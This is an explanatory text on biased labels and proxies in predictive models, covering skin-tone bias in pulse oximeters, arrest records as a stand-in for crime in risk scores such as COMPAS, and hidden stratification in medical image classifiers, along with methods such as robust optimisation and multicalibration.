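The effect of the skin pigment melanin does not cancel out completely at step 2. It would if melanin dimmed each colour by a fixed fraction, because the pulsing and steady parts would then shrink equally. Experiments on live pigs, described in *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry*, showed that pigmented skin weakens the response of red-light absorption to changes in oxygen, so R rises too little as oxygen falls. If R should reach 1 at a saturation of 85% but reaches only 0.9, the formula gives 87.5%, and the patient appears better oxygenated than they are.

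The light source may contribute to the bias. An ordinary light-emitting diode emits a band of wavelengths, and melanin absorbs the shorter ones more strongly, so the light reaching the blood differs from the light assumed in the calibration. *Ninety years of pulse oximetry* describes a simulation by Bierman and colleagues in which the width of that band affected the size of the bias.

A pulse oximeter does not measure skin pigment and uses one calibration curve for everyone, so the curve suits people who resemble the volunteers it was based on. Early developers did not test the technology on racially diverse populations.

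### Low oxygen that the device missed

Researchers first reported problems with pulse oximeters on darker skin nearly 40 years ago, according to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. The issue drew wide attention only in 2020, when Covid-19 had made oximeter readings central to care decisions and Sjoding and colleagues compared the readings with arterial blood tests in existing hospital records.

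One set of records came from adults receiving oxygen at the University of Michigan Hospital in the first seven months of 2020, and the other from intensive care units at 178 hospitals in 2014 and 2015. The researchers paired each blood test with an oximeter reading taken within ten minutes. They looked for *occult hypoxaemia*, which they defined as an arterial saturation below 88% despite an oximeter reading of 92% to 96%.

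| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan Hospital | 11.7% (88 of 749 readings) | 3.6% (99 of 2,778) |
| 178 hospitals | 17.0% (160 of 939) | 6.2% (546 of 8,795) |

The Michigan rate for both groups combined is 5.3%. A hospital that checked only this figure would have underestimated the risk to Black patients by more than half.

Adjusting for age, sex and the state of the patient's circulation barely changed the Michigan rates. But the design has other weaknesses. A patient's oxygen level can change in ten minutes, doctors order arterial tests mainly for sicker patients, and the records contained race but not skin colour.

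Later work found the disparity outside adult intensive care. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* reports occult hypoxaemia in 9.6% of readings for Black children and 5.8% for White children. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* found the disparity on the general wards of US veterans' hospitals. It also found that good agreement between an oximeter reading and a blood test gave some reassurance that a later normal reading was not missing low oxygen, but less for Black patients than for White patients. A single blood test therefore cannot establish whether a patient's oximeter is reliable.

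### Studies that measured skin colour

The best evidence on pigment itself comes from England. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, tested five fingertip devices that the National Health Service had given Covid patients to use at home. They studied 903 patients in 24 intensive care units and deliberately over-represented people with darker skin. A handheld spectrophotometer measured the colour of each patient's hand, so the study did not rely on race. Staff took oximeter readings immediately before drawing arterial blood, which removed most of the time gap between the two measurements.

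Pulse oximeter readings were 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on average for patients with dark skin than for those with light skin, depending on the device. The home-monitoring scheme told patients to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or below. Many readings lie close to that cutoff, so even a small upward shift moves many of them above it. Among measurements where the true saturation was 92% or less, the devices read above 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of cases for dark skin and 1.2% to 26.9% for light skin. False alarms were less common on darker skin.

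Other studies have found no such effect. *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation*, a systematic review, covered 18 prospective clinical studies, and nine reported no inaccuracy related to skin tone. Some of those nine had little chance of detecting any. The largest enrolled 400 patients in Australia and New Zealand, but only one was classified as dark-skinned. Another, with 295 emergency patients, found no difference in accuracy, but the devices worked poorly more often on darker skin.

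*Performance of pulse oximeters as a function of race* has a similar limitation. It graded the skin colour of 579 patients and found no clinically significant difference, but 90% of its measurements came from people in the lighter grades. It also used a single advanced oximeter, which may be better than most.

*Accuracy and Bias of Pulse Oximetry in the Intensive Care Unit* (2026) is harder to dismiss, because it was prospective and measured skin colour at the finger as well as the hand. It did not demonstrate a skin-tone bias in any of three devices. However, it found large random errors, and two of the devices did not meet the accuracy standard the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set in 2013. Random errors that large can hide an average shift of about one point, so the result is compatible with the English one. On balance, the bias looks real for many devices, but its size varies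 between them, and a result for one model is weak evidence about another.

### Why relabelling worked for knees but not for oximeters

Pierson and colleagues did not need new X-rays, because the existing images contained information that the old grade left out. Once they trained the network on a better target, it could score a new patient from the same kind of X-ray, without a report of the patient's pain. The old grade was an invalid target, and replacing it fixed part of the problem.

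A stored oximeter reading contains much less information than a knee X-ray. A reading of 93% might come from a patient whose arterial saturation is 93% or from one whose saturation is 87%, and retraining on the readings can't distinguish the two patients. An arterial sample reveals the error, but most patients never have one because it requires a needle in an artery.

Even with arterial saturation as the label, a model that receives only the pulse oximeter's reading would learn one correction for everybody, much like the manufacturer's curve. Correcting for skin pigment requires a measurement of pigment or a device whose optics are less sensitive to it. Race is a poor substitute for measuring pigment because skin colour varies widely within each racial group.

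### Decisions, labels and automatic control

An oximeter reading often determines whether a patient qualifies for care. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, describes a hospital sending a Black patient home with a reading of 92% when the patient's true saturation is lower. People with chronic lung disease can qualify for oxygen at home if their reading is below 88%. If a patient's saturation is 87% but the oximeter reads two points high, it will show 89% and the patient will not qualify.

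It is less certain how much harm has followed. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, found fairly consistent evidence that patients with occult hypoxaemia do worse than other patients. Some studies suggest that Black patients whose low oxygen goes undetected also receive poorer treatment than White patients in the same position. But the studies are few and use different methods, and the review found the evidence insufficient for firm conclusions about unequal harm.

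Oximeter readings can also become labels, as sleep clinics often use them to count breathing interruptions and grade sleep apnoea. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a study that used airflow as the second measure. Oxygen-based scoring picked up roughly 20% fewer of the interruptions visible in the airflow for Black participants than for White ones. Airflow alone cannot rule out that some of this difference arises because oxygen truly falls by different amounts in the two groups after similar interruptions.

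If a company trains software to predict these oxygen-based counts, an input related to skin colour, such as the signal from an optical wristband, can do the same harm as the postcode in the hypothetical hospital. Software that uses only the sound of the patient's breathing may avoid this harm. But it would seem to overcount interruptions in Black patients when tested against the oximeter, and a developer might wrongly adjust its counts to match the oximeter's.

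An automatic oxygen controller raises or lowers a patient's oxygen supply until the reading matches a set-point. If the set-point is T and the oximeter reads b points too high, the controller holds the true saturation at

T − b.

If the set-point is 94% and the oximeter reads two points high, the patient stays at 92% while the display shows 94%. A more precise controller does not help, because the displayed reading is already on target. It may even remove a margin of safety, if nurses adjusting the oxygen by hand tend to keep patients a little above the target.

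One possible response is to raise the target reading for some patients. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* cites work by Jubran and Tobin in which a reading of 92% reliably indicated adequate oxygen in White patients, while Black patients needed a reading of 95%. But raising the target for everyone in a racial group would give some of them more oxygen than they need, which can also do harm.

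### US regulation

The FDA's 2013 guidance recommended, but did not require, that manufacturers test oximeters on people with a range of skin colours. A study led by Johns Hopkins researchers, reported in Sleep Review, found that only 25% of the agency's clearance summaries since 2016 contained any of 17 terms relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour, up from 4.1% before the guidance. A summary may omit a test that the manufacturer ran, so the figures measure disclosure more directly than testing.

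After a public warning in 2021 and two advisory meetings, the FDA issued new draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, in January 2025. It recommends testing each new device on at least 150 healthy volunteers, with at least a quarter of them in each of three bands of skin tone. Researchers would assess skin tone both by eye and with an instrument, and collect at least 3,000 pairs of oximeter and arterial measurements.

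The device's overall root-mean-square error should be below 3%. Its average error should also differ between skin-tone bands by less than 1.5 percentage points when arterial saturation is above 85%, and by less than 3.5 points when saturation is between 70% and 85%. A similar limit applies to the instrument's measurements of skin colour.

These limits would rule out the worst devices, but a device could meet them and still miss low oxygen much more often on dark skin. The five English devices had average gaps of 0.6 to 1.5 points, at or below the proposed limit for higher saturations. Yet at the 94% cutoff, all five missed low oxygen more often on dark skin, by at least 5.3 percentage points and by 35.3 for the worst device. Testing for missed cases near the cutoffs doctors use would address this more directly.

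Healthy volunteers also lack the anaemia and poor circulation that complicate readings in very ill patients. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* acknowledges this limitation in its laboratory data, but argues that the absence of those complications makes the effect of pigment easier to isolate. Lipnick and colleagues, whose critique Medical Brief summarises, welcomed the draft as a great step forward but warned that it could have unintended negative consequences unless it was refined.

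The FDA expects some devices already on sale to meet the new criteria without significant modification, and it plans to review their updated labels within 30 days. MedTech Dive reports that devices that perform comparably across skin tones should be prominently labeled as doing so.

The draft has moved slowly since. In *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, the FDA put the pulse oximeter guidance on a list of documents still in development, below both of its priority lists. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the fiscal 2027 list, published on 1 October 2026, moved the final version up to the second tier, for documents the agency will publish if resources permit. The 2013 recommendations therefore remained in place in autumn 2026, and the new ones will also be non-binding if the agency finalises them.

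## Arrest records as a measure of crime

Researchers could expose the faults in the health-care score, the knee grade and the pulse oximeter because they had a better measurement for at least some patients. Nobody has a comparable measure of crime. Courts and parole boards in the United States use risk scores to help decide whom to release before trial, how to sentence people and whom to parole. The scores are meant to estimate whether a person will commit another offence. Undetected offences leave no record, so developers train the scores on a proxy, usually whether police arrest the person again.

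An arrest depends on both what a person did and where the police were looking. Beckett and colleagues used surveys and direct observation to estimate who was delivering drugs in Seattle, and compared this with who was arrested for it. They found that the concentration of police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people than for white people who did the same thing. Cai and colleagues measured speeding from the movement of mobile phones and found that ticketing varied between neighbourhoods even after they adjusted for the amount of speeding.

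The hidden group here is people whom the police are unusually likely or unlikely to catch for the same conduct. The missing variable is the chance that an offence leads to an arrest.

### When an extra variable does harm

In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024), Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel showed that giving a model every available variable can be a mistake when the label is systematically wrong, although many scholars advise it because a model can ignore a useless variable. By their criterion, a developer should leave out a variable if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, it is positively correlated with the label and negatively correlated with the true outcome, or the reverse.

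Two hypothetical neighbourhoods have 1,000 people each. In both, 400 people commit one offence every year and the other 600 never offend. Each year the police arrest a random 80% of offenders in the heavily policed neighbourhood and a random 20% in the lightly policed one, and they never arrest an innocent person. A developer trains one model to predict this year's arrests from last year's arrests alone, and another to predict them from last year's arrests and the neighbourhood. With enough data, each model's score for a person is the share of people with the same inputs whom the police arrest this year.

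| | People | Will offend | Score without neighbourhood | Score with neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrested last year, heavily policed | 320 | 100% | 68% | 80% |
| Arrested last year, lightly policed | 80 | 100% | 68% | 20% |
| Not arrested, heavily policed | 680 | 12% | 8% | 9% |
| Not arrested, lightly policed | 920 | 35% | 8% | 7% |

Adding the neighbourhood improves the prediction of arrest, lowering the mean squared error from 0.102 to 0.091, but worsens the prediction of crime, raising that error from 0.194 to 0.207. Among people with no arrest last year, those in the lightly policed area are three times as likely to offend, because a clean record there is weak evidence of innocence. Yet the model that includes the neighbourhood gives them the lower score. It also scores 80 people who are certain to offend at 20%, so a judge who detained everyone above 50% would now release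 them.

### Why the criterion works

Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the proxy, X the inputs already in the model and Z the variable under consideration. The simple model predicts the average of Y′ given X, and the fuller model predicts the average of Y′ given X and Z. The theorem concerns their mean squared errors (MSE) on the true outcome:

MSE with Z − MSE without Z = G − 2K.

G is the amount by which Z reduces the error in predicting the proxy. K is the average covariance between the fuller model's score and the true outcome among people with the same X. The paper's supplement proves this in three steps:

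1. Expand both squared errors. The average of Y² appears in both and cancels, which leaves the difference between the averages of the squared scores, minus twice the difference between the averages of score times Y.
2. Both scores have the same overall average, that of Y′. The difference between their average squares is therefore the difference between their variances, which equals G.
3. Among people with the same X, the simple score is the average of the fuller score. This makes the remaining difference equal to K.

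G cannot be negative, because extra information never worsens the best prediction of the label a model is trained on. So if K is zero or negative, adding Z cannot reduce the error on crime, and it increases that error if it changes any prediction. In the example, G is 0.0116 and K is −0.0011, so the error on crime rises by 0.0138.

The rule about opposite signs needs one more assumption, that the fuller score has the form f(X) + cZ, with the same c for everyone. The sign of c then matches the correlation between Z and the proxy given X, and K is c times the average covariance between Z and the true outcome given X. If the two correlations have opposite signs, K is negative. (In the two neighbourhoods the effect of Z depends on the arrest record, so the rule does not strictly apply, but the theorem does.)

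Opposite signs justify leaving a variable out, but they are not necessary. Including a variable changes the error by G − 2K, so it does harm whenever K is less than half of G. In the linear case with a positive c, this happens when the variable's covariance with the true outcome is less than half its covariance with the proxy.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues simulated a model in which all variables have a variance of 1 and police enforcement in a neighbourhood raises arrests directly. They varied how strongly the neighbourhood also affects behaviour. With their settings, the supplement's formulas imply that the signs are opposite only while that effect is below about 0.09, but leaving the neighbourhood out gives the smaller error until the effect reaches about 0.38. If the neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour, including it raises the error on crime from 0.98 to 1.14, which is worse than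 the error of 1 from giving everybody the average score.

However, the supplement proves that extra variables help, or at worst make no difference, when the label error is pure noise, meaning that the proxy equals the true outcome plus an error independent of all the inputs.

### Evidence from arrests and from medical records

A developer can use arrest records to check how neighbourhood correlates with rearrest, which is half of the criterion. The other half concerns offending, which the records do not contain. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues therefore combined real arrests with simulated crimes. They used 25,918 felony arrests from a large US county between 2013 and 2019 to train models that predict rearrest from age and number of past arrests, with or without an indicator for a heavily policed district.

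They then gave each person a simulated probability of offending:

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), with s = −1 − age/100 + (past arrests)/2 + ρZ.

Z is 1 for an arrest in a heavily policed district, and ρ is the assumed link between district and crime among people of the same age and record. The model without Z was better at telling future offenders from others when ρ was negative, while the model with Z was better when ρ was sufficiently positive. Whether to include Z therefore depends on the value of ρ, which nobody has measured and this exercise cannot determine.

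The care-management records allow a more direct test because they contain both cost and illness. The researchers trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 inputs and one with 128, leaving out past spending and demographic details. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic conditions, and more Black patients.

An extra input can make the error worse when the target is invalid, as with the postcode in the hypothetical hospital. A developer who keeps adding variables as long as they improve the prediction of rearrest will get no warning of this.

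Islev, Gaebler and Goel (2026) point out in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* that developers cannot tell from the criterion which variables to drop. Deleting one variable may achieve little if others carry the same information. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme and altered the scores to favour men. They removed names, pronouns and other signs of gender, then converted the text into lists of numbers as a language model would. Given the numbers for a random man and a random woman, a model could still identify which was which 81% of the time.

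Their alternative is to use only inputs that experts consider relevant, here 396 measures such as grades and work experience. Adding the text-derived numbers to these measures improved predictions of the altered scores and worsened predictions of the original ones. The method suits this setting because the admissions officers had scored applicants on much the same measures. In criminal justice, the most obviously relevant input is a person's past arrests, which have the same fault as the label.

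*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) also found that biased labels do more damage when the inputs strongly reveal group membership, and that removing such inputs can help. But in data on COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in Florida, the inputs reveal race only weakly, and even the strongest label bias the researchers injected did not significantly change their fairness measure. The benefit of dropping variables therefore depends on the data set.

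### How much error would overturn a finding?

COMPAS became the best-known case in this field in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica analysed its scores in Broward County. Among defendants with no later arrest, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants (a higher false positive rate). Among those with a later arrest, it had rated white defendants low-risk more often than Black defendants (a higher false negative rate). Critics replied that the score was calibrated across the two groups but, like ProPublica, they used arrests to measure reoffending.

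Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) asked in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* how much label error would overturn these findings. In this kind of *sensitivity analysis*, researchers don't estimate the actual error but assume an amount, work out the best and worst cases, and repeat this for larger amounts.

They made two simplifying assumptions and call both implausible. The first is that the police never arrest people who have not reoffended. The second is that arrests capture all reoffending by Black defendants, so the only "hidden recidivists" (people who reoffend without being caught) are white. In their supplement, they show how to drop the second assumption.

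The recorded false positive rate for white defendants was 23%, and the false negative rate was 48%. White defendants whose reoffending went unrecorded are wrongly counted among those who did not reoffend. Moving them to the correct group raises the white false positive rate only if COMPAS had rated fewer than 23% of them high-risk, and lowers the white false negative rate only if it had rated more than 52% of them high-risk. These conditions cannot both be true, so under these assumptions, correcting for unrecorded crime by white defendants cannot shrink both of the racial gaps that ProPublica reported.

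Fogliato and colleagues tested a popular defence of COMPAS, that the gaps between Black and white defendants merely reflect a higher rearrest rate among Black defendants. They supposed that 12% of white defendants had reoffended without being rearrested, which makes the two groups' reoffending rates equal. The gaps grew for most ways of dividing these undetected reoffenders between high-risk and low-risk ratings.

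The finding that COMPAS is calibrated is fragile. The score would fail a standard statistical test of calibration if there were only 20 hidden recidivists, all with a score of 8 out of 10. If at most a tenth of the recidivists at any score level were hidden, it would take 30.

The same method cast doubt on a finding of bias in Pennsylvania. A score the researchers built from state sentencing data overestimated white offenders' risk of rearrest relative to Black offenders'. But the score could still be calibrated for crime if 6.9% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest. An agency that lowered white offenders' scores to match the arrest data might therefore make its predictions of crime less fair.

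These are extreme cases, in which the hidden recidivists have the scores that would change the result most. Fogliato and colleagues expect them to be spread across the scores in practice, which would make the range narrower. But narrowing it requires further assumptions, and the result can then depend more on those assumptions than on the data. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) reproduced the COMPAS bounds and then added the assumption that an offender's chance of arrest does not depend on any personal characteristic except race. This reduced the range for the false negative rate to a single number. The assumption cannot be tested with the COMPAS data, and the evidence on policing suggests that it is false. Fawkes and colleagues warn that unrealistic assumptions give a false sense of security, and advise analysts to start with as few as possible.

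### Correcting the label with known error rates

If analysts know how often the label is wrong, they can do more than set bounds. Let m be the share of offenders whom the police miss and w the share of non-offenders whom they arrest. Then

P(arrest) = (1 − m) × P(offence) + w × [1 − P(offence)],

and rearranging gives

P(offence) = [P(arrest) − w] / (1 − m − w).

In the two hypothetical neighbourhoods w is 0, and 1 − m is 0.8 in one and 0.2 in the other. Dividing each score that uses neighbourhood by that neighbourhood's value of 1 − m gives 100%, 100%, 12% and 35%, which are exactly right. Neighbourhood, the variable that did harm, is now essential because the correction differs between neighbourhoods. A single correction for everyone would leave the ranking of people unchanged and would not help the hidden group.

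The rates are hard to know. Suppose the analyst believes that the police in the lightly policed area catch 40% of offenders, but they catch only 20%. The corrected scores there will be 50% and 17%, half of what they should be, and the analyst cannot detect the error from the arrest records.

Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, built this kind of correction into training. They also accounted for how a decision, such as enrolling someone in a programme, can change both the outcome and the error rates. In simulations, their method was 73% to 75% accurate when they supplied the true error rates and 65% to 69% accurate when it had to estimate them. A model trained on the true outcome reached 77%. They did not test the method on arrests. It assumes that error rates are the same for everyone who receives the same decision, and uneven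 policing violates that assumption.

Estimating the rates requires some outside fact, which Guerdan and colleagues call an anchor. If a certain kind of defendant were sure to reoffend, for example, that group's rearrest rate would show how often the police catch offenders. The overall rate of offending, if known, would also be an anchor.

In a 2020 paper, Fogliato and colleagues used two such estimators on the COMPAS data to estimate the share of reoffenders who escape arrest. The first assumes that at least some defendants of each race are certain to reoffend, and it gave 12% to 18% for white defendants and 7% to 12% for Black defendants. The second assumes that the recorded characteristics determine exactly who reoffends, and it gave 54% to 55% for white defendants and 42% to 44% for Black defendants. The researchers consider the assumptions unlikely to hold, and the data cannot be used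 to choose between the two sets of figures.

Comparing several imperfect labels can sometimes make up for not having a correct one. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) presents a method for cases with at least three. Criminal records contain three (arrest, conviction and imprisonment), but all of them miss crimes the police never discovered, so comparing them cannot show how many of those crimes there were.

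### Are arrests for violent crime more reliable?

Some researchers answer these objections by counting only arrests for violent offences. Beck and Blumstein concluded that such arrests could be an almost racially unbiased measure of involvement in crime. The best evidence for this comes from the National Crime Victimization Survey, which asks a national sample of households about crimes against them. For the four violent crimes that both sources cover, the racial mix of offenders reported in the survey roughly matches that of people arrested. Police also have less discretion over arrests for violent crimes than for minor ones.

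This argument makes a large racial bias in the national totals unlikely, but matching totals do not show that every violent offender has the same chance of arrest. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) examined about 3.5 million violent incidents that police recorded in 16 states between 2007 and 2016, each with one offender and one victim. The table gives the share that led to an arrest.

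| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

For assault and robbery, the police were more likely to arrest white offenders than Black offenders, the reverse of the pattern for drugs. Most of the gap came from differences between places. In Memphis 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. Within each city the rates for Black and white offenders were similar, but Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's incidents with a Black offender and only 5% of those with a white one. The cause is unclear. Police may put less effort into crimes against Black victims, residents who distrust the police may cooperate less, or departments may record crimes differently.

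A risk score trained on rearrests across Tennessee would underestimate reoffending in Memphis. Adding the city as an input would probably make this worse. It would lower the scores of Memphis defendants, even though a given arrest record implies more past offending in Memphis than in Nashville.

Arrests also don't reliably track serious offences better than minor ones. Police made an arrest in about a quarter of recorded rapes, so a score that pools all violent rearrests will tend to underestimate the risk from sex offenders. Fogliato and colleagues suggest either correcting for this or predicting one type of crime at a time, as some existing tools for partner violence do.

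The police figures show lower arrest rates for Black offenders, while the survey shows no clear difference. Reporting may explain part of this apparent conflict. Victims reported about two in five violent crimes to the police in 2019, and some evidence suggests that Black victims report more often than white victims. Since most violent crime takes place between people of the same race, more reporting by Black victims could offset fewer arrests of Black offenders per reported crime.

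The survey cannot supply better training labels either, because it does not track whether particular defendants reoffend. The police data have no identifiers for offenders and omit unreported crimes. Asking offenders directly about their crimes comes closest to measuring the missing variable. The Pathways to Desistance study did this over several years, but only with adolescents in Philadelphia and Maricopa County, Arizona, whose chances of arrest may be quite different from those of an adult in Memphis.

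## Medical image classifiers that fail on unlabelled kinds of case

A classifier can fail a small hidden group even when the group's labels are correct, if training minimizes only the average error. This differs from the failures involving arrest records and hospital bills, where the labels are inaccurate measures of what they stand for.

The best-known example concerns pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors usually treat it with a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. The label "pneumothorax" therefore covers both patients with a drain, who are at almost no further risk, and untreated patients, whose lives may be in danger. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) call this *hidden stratification*. The data contain kinds of case that nobody has labelled, and a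 model may do much worse on some of them than its overall score suggests.

### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

A radiologist reviewed the errors of a neural network trained on CXR-14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. The radiologist then checked each pneumothorax image in the test set for a drain and found that 80% showed one.

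| | All pneumothoraces | With a drain | Without a drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Share detected, at 50% specificity | 94% | 99% | 85% |

AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a random image with the condition than to a random image without it, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The overall AUC closely matched earlier published results and did not indicate a problem.

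A drain is such a good clue that a classifier could do well by looking for nothing else. Suppose it gave one high score to every image with a drain and one low score to every other image, and no patient without a pneumothorax had a drain. It would rank the 80% correctly every time and guess on the other 20%, for an AUC of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. That is better than the real network's 0.87, yet the classifier would be useless for finding untreated patients. (Some patients have drains for other reasons, so a real drain detector would score lower.)

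Training encourages this shortcut because it minimises the average loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are. Once a network recognises chest drains, its loss is low on most pneumothorax images. The untreated cases are few and hard, and classifying them correctly barely changes the average.

The label passes the Oracle Test, since a perfect predictor of pneumothorax would find the untreated cases too, and the image shows the collapse, so the problem is neither an invalid target nor a missing input. The missing variable is whether the patient has been treated, and the classifier fails because the average gives so little weight to untreated patients. The distinction is not perfectly clean, though. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues say the labels are especially accurate for images with drains, which suggests more errors among the rest, and radiologists themselves often miss small untreated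 pneumothoraces.

### Fractures, joints and dolphins

The same team found performance gaps in two collections of bone X-rays. A hip-fracture detector with an AUC of 0.994 caught 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of subtle fractures and 91.1% of cervical fractures, a less common type. The test included 38 subtle fractures, so the detector missed about four of them, although the difference was statistically significant.

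The other collection, MURA, labels limb X-rays only as normal or abnormal. The classifier's AUC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for images with metal implants and 0.76 for those with degenerative joint disease. Metal implants, which are very easy to see, were much rarer than joint disease, so rarity alone does not determine which group the classifier does badly on.

To test causes directly, the researchers used CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 photographs in 20 broad classes, each made up of five narrower ones. They trained a network using only the broad class labels. Removing three-quarters of the dolphin images from the training data lowered accuracy on marine mammals from 69% to 65%, but accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%. Giving a quarter of the mountain images a wrong label lowered accuracy on mountains by 17 percentage points and accuracy on their broad class by only 5.

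Finding the drain problem took a radiologist's time and some luck, because an auditor has to notice the pattern. Labelling every kind of case in advance takes even longer and covers only the kinds somebody thought of. Several methods are designed to work without such labels.

### A bound on every large group

The *worst-fraction loss*, which statisticians call conditional value at risk, is the mean loss over the fraction α of examples with the highest losses. It is at least as high as the mean loss of any group that makes up a fraction α or more of the data. This is because the group's highest-loss members, taken until they make up a fraction α of the data, have a mean loss at least as high as the whole group's. Their mean cannot exceed the worst-fraction loss, which is the highest mean loss of any set that size.

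In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pneumothorax images, 100 show no drain:

| | Number | Loss on each image |
|---|---|---|
| Drain, easy | 850 | 0.1 |
| Drain, hard | 50 | 1.0 |
| No drain, hard | 60 | 0.8 |
| No drain, easier | 40 | 0.3 |

The average loss is 0.195, but the images without drains average 0.60. The worst 10% of images are the 50 with a loss of 1.0 and 50 of those with a loss of 0.8, so their mean loss is 0.90. A developer who knows nothing about drains can therefore be sure that no group of 100 or more images has a mean loss above 0.90. Reducing that figure to 0.5 would guarantee that the mean loss for untreated patients is at most 0.5.

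At an α of 20%, the worst images have a mean loss of 0.575, below the untreated patients' 0.60, so the bound no longer covers those patients. *Fairness in Survival Analysis with Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) explains that an α larger than a group's share of the data protects the group only in combination with others. At an α of 5%, the bound holds, but the worst 50 images all show drains, and training on them may not help untreated patients.

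Measuring the loss on a small group also takes a lot of data. According to *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026), estimating the average loss on the worst fraction α of cases as precisely as an ordinary mean can take 1/α times as many examples, or 100 times as many when that fraction is 1%.

The loss also has to be graded. If it is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and the model errs on a fraction e of examples, where e is less than α, then the worst-fraction loss is e/α. Lowering it is therefore the same as lowering the overall error rate, and the hidden group gets no extra weight.

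### Distributionally robust optimisation

*Distributionally robust optimisation* trains a model to do well under the worst reweighting of the data within set limits. One version caps each example's weight at 1/α, which is equivalent to minimising the worst-fraction loss.

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, limit the reweighting differently. Each example gets a weight w, the weights average 1, and the average of (w − 1)² may not exceed r. Training minimises the highest weighted loss that such weights can produce. Putting all the weight on a group that is 10% of the data means a weight of 10 inside it and 0 outside, so the average of (w − 1)² is

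0.1 × 81 + 0.9 × 1 = 9.

When r is at least 9, the group's mean loss is one of the weighted losses allowed, so the highest weighted loss is at least as high as the group's mean loss. The paper sets r at (1/α − 1)², which is 81 here. This is safe but makes the bound looser than necessary. In practice, the algorithm picks a threshold, ignores every example with a loss below it, and minimises the average squared amount by which the other losses exceed it.

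Hashimoto and colleagues were worried about a feedback loop in which people whom a product serves badly stop using it, leaving even less data from their group for the next round of training. The researchers built text-autocomplete systems from tweets in a majority and a minority dialect and collected feedback from 1,000 online workers, who each copied out tweets in one dialect. Robust training raised median satisfaction for the minority dialect from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share willing to keep using the system from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for the majority dialect. The workers did not necessarily speak the dialect they were assigned, and the researchers simulated the effects over time from the survey answers.

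### Multicalibration

*Multicalibration* protects groups chosen in advance, each defined by a rule that a computer can apply to the inputs. Within every group, about 30% of the cases that the model scores at 30% must have the condition, and likewise for every other score. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) proved that, for any collection of large groups, there is a suitable predictor only slightly more complex than the rules that define the groups.

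An algorithm can build such a predictor by repeated correction. It looks for a group and a score at which the predictions are off on average, and shifts them. If these cases make up a share q of the population and their predictions are off by δ on average, shifting them by δ lowers the mean squared error by qδ². The error cannot fall below zero, so the corrections must eventually stop.

For the pneumothorax classifier, the list would need a rule that picks out images without a drain, or something close to it. The corrections would then make the scores for untreated patients correct on average, but not necessarily useful. A classifier would pass the check for that group even if it gave every image without a drain the same score, equal to the rate of pneumothorax among them.

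Multicalibration does not help a group that no rule can pick out. In the version of the hospital example with a correct label, a model that uses only age predicts an average of 1.8 too few illnesses per patient for the 100 patients and 0.2 too many per patient for the 900. Its predictions are right on average at every age, so it is already calibrated for every group that can be defined by age.

The worst-fraction loss covers the 100. With squared error and no noise, the worst tenth has a mean loss of 3.24. Robust training would reduce this by raising every prediction by 0.8, leaving the model 1 illness too low for the 100 and 1 too high for the 900. The loss for the 100 falls to 1, while the average loss rises from 0.36 to 1. Without the missing variable, robust training can only shift error from one group to the other.

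### Clustering a model's internal features

A trained network turns each image into a list of numbers, called its features, before making a prediction. If two kinds of case with the same label had identical features, the network would do equally well on both. So a gap in performance means the features separate them at least partly, as Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) point out in *No Subclass Left Behind*.

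GEORGE trains an ordinary classifier, clusters its features within each class, and trains a second classifier to minimise the loss of the worst cluster. On Waterbirds, a benchmark in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, it raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 63.3% to 76.2%. On CelebA, where the task is to spot blond hair and few of the blond celebrities are men, it raised worst-group accuracy from 40.3% to 53.7%. Training with the true group labels reached 89.3%, and GEORGE reached 87.3% when it clustered the features of a large pretrained network instead.

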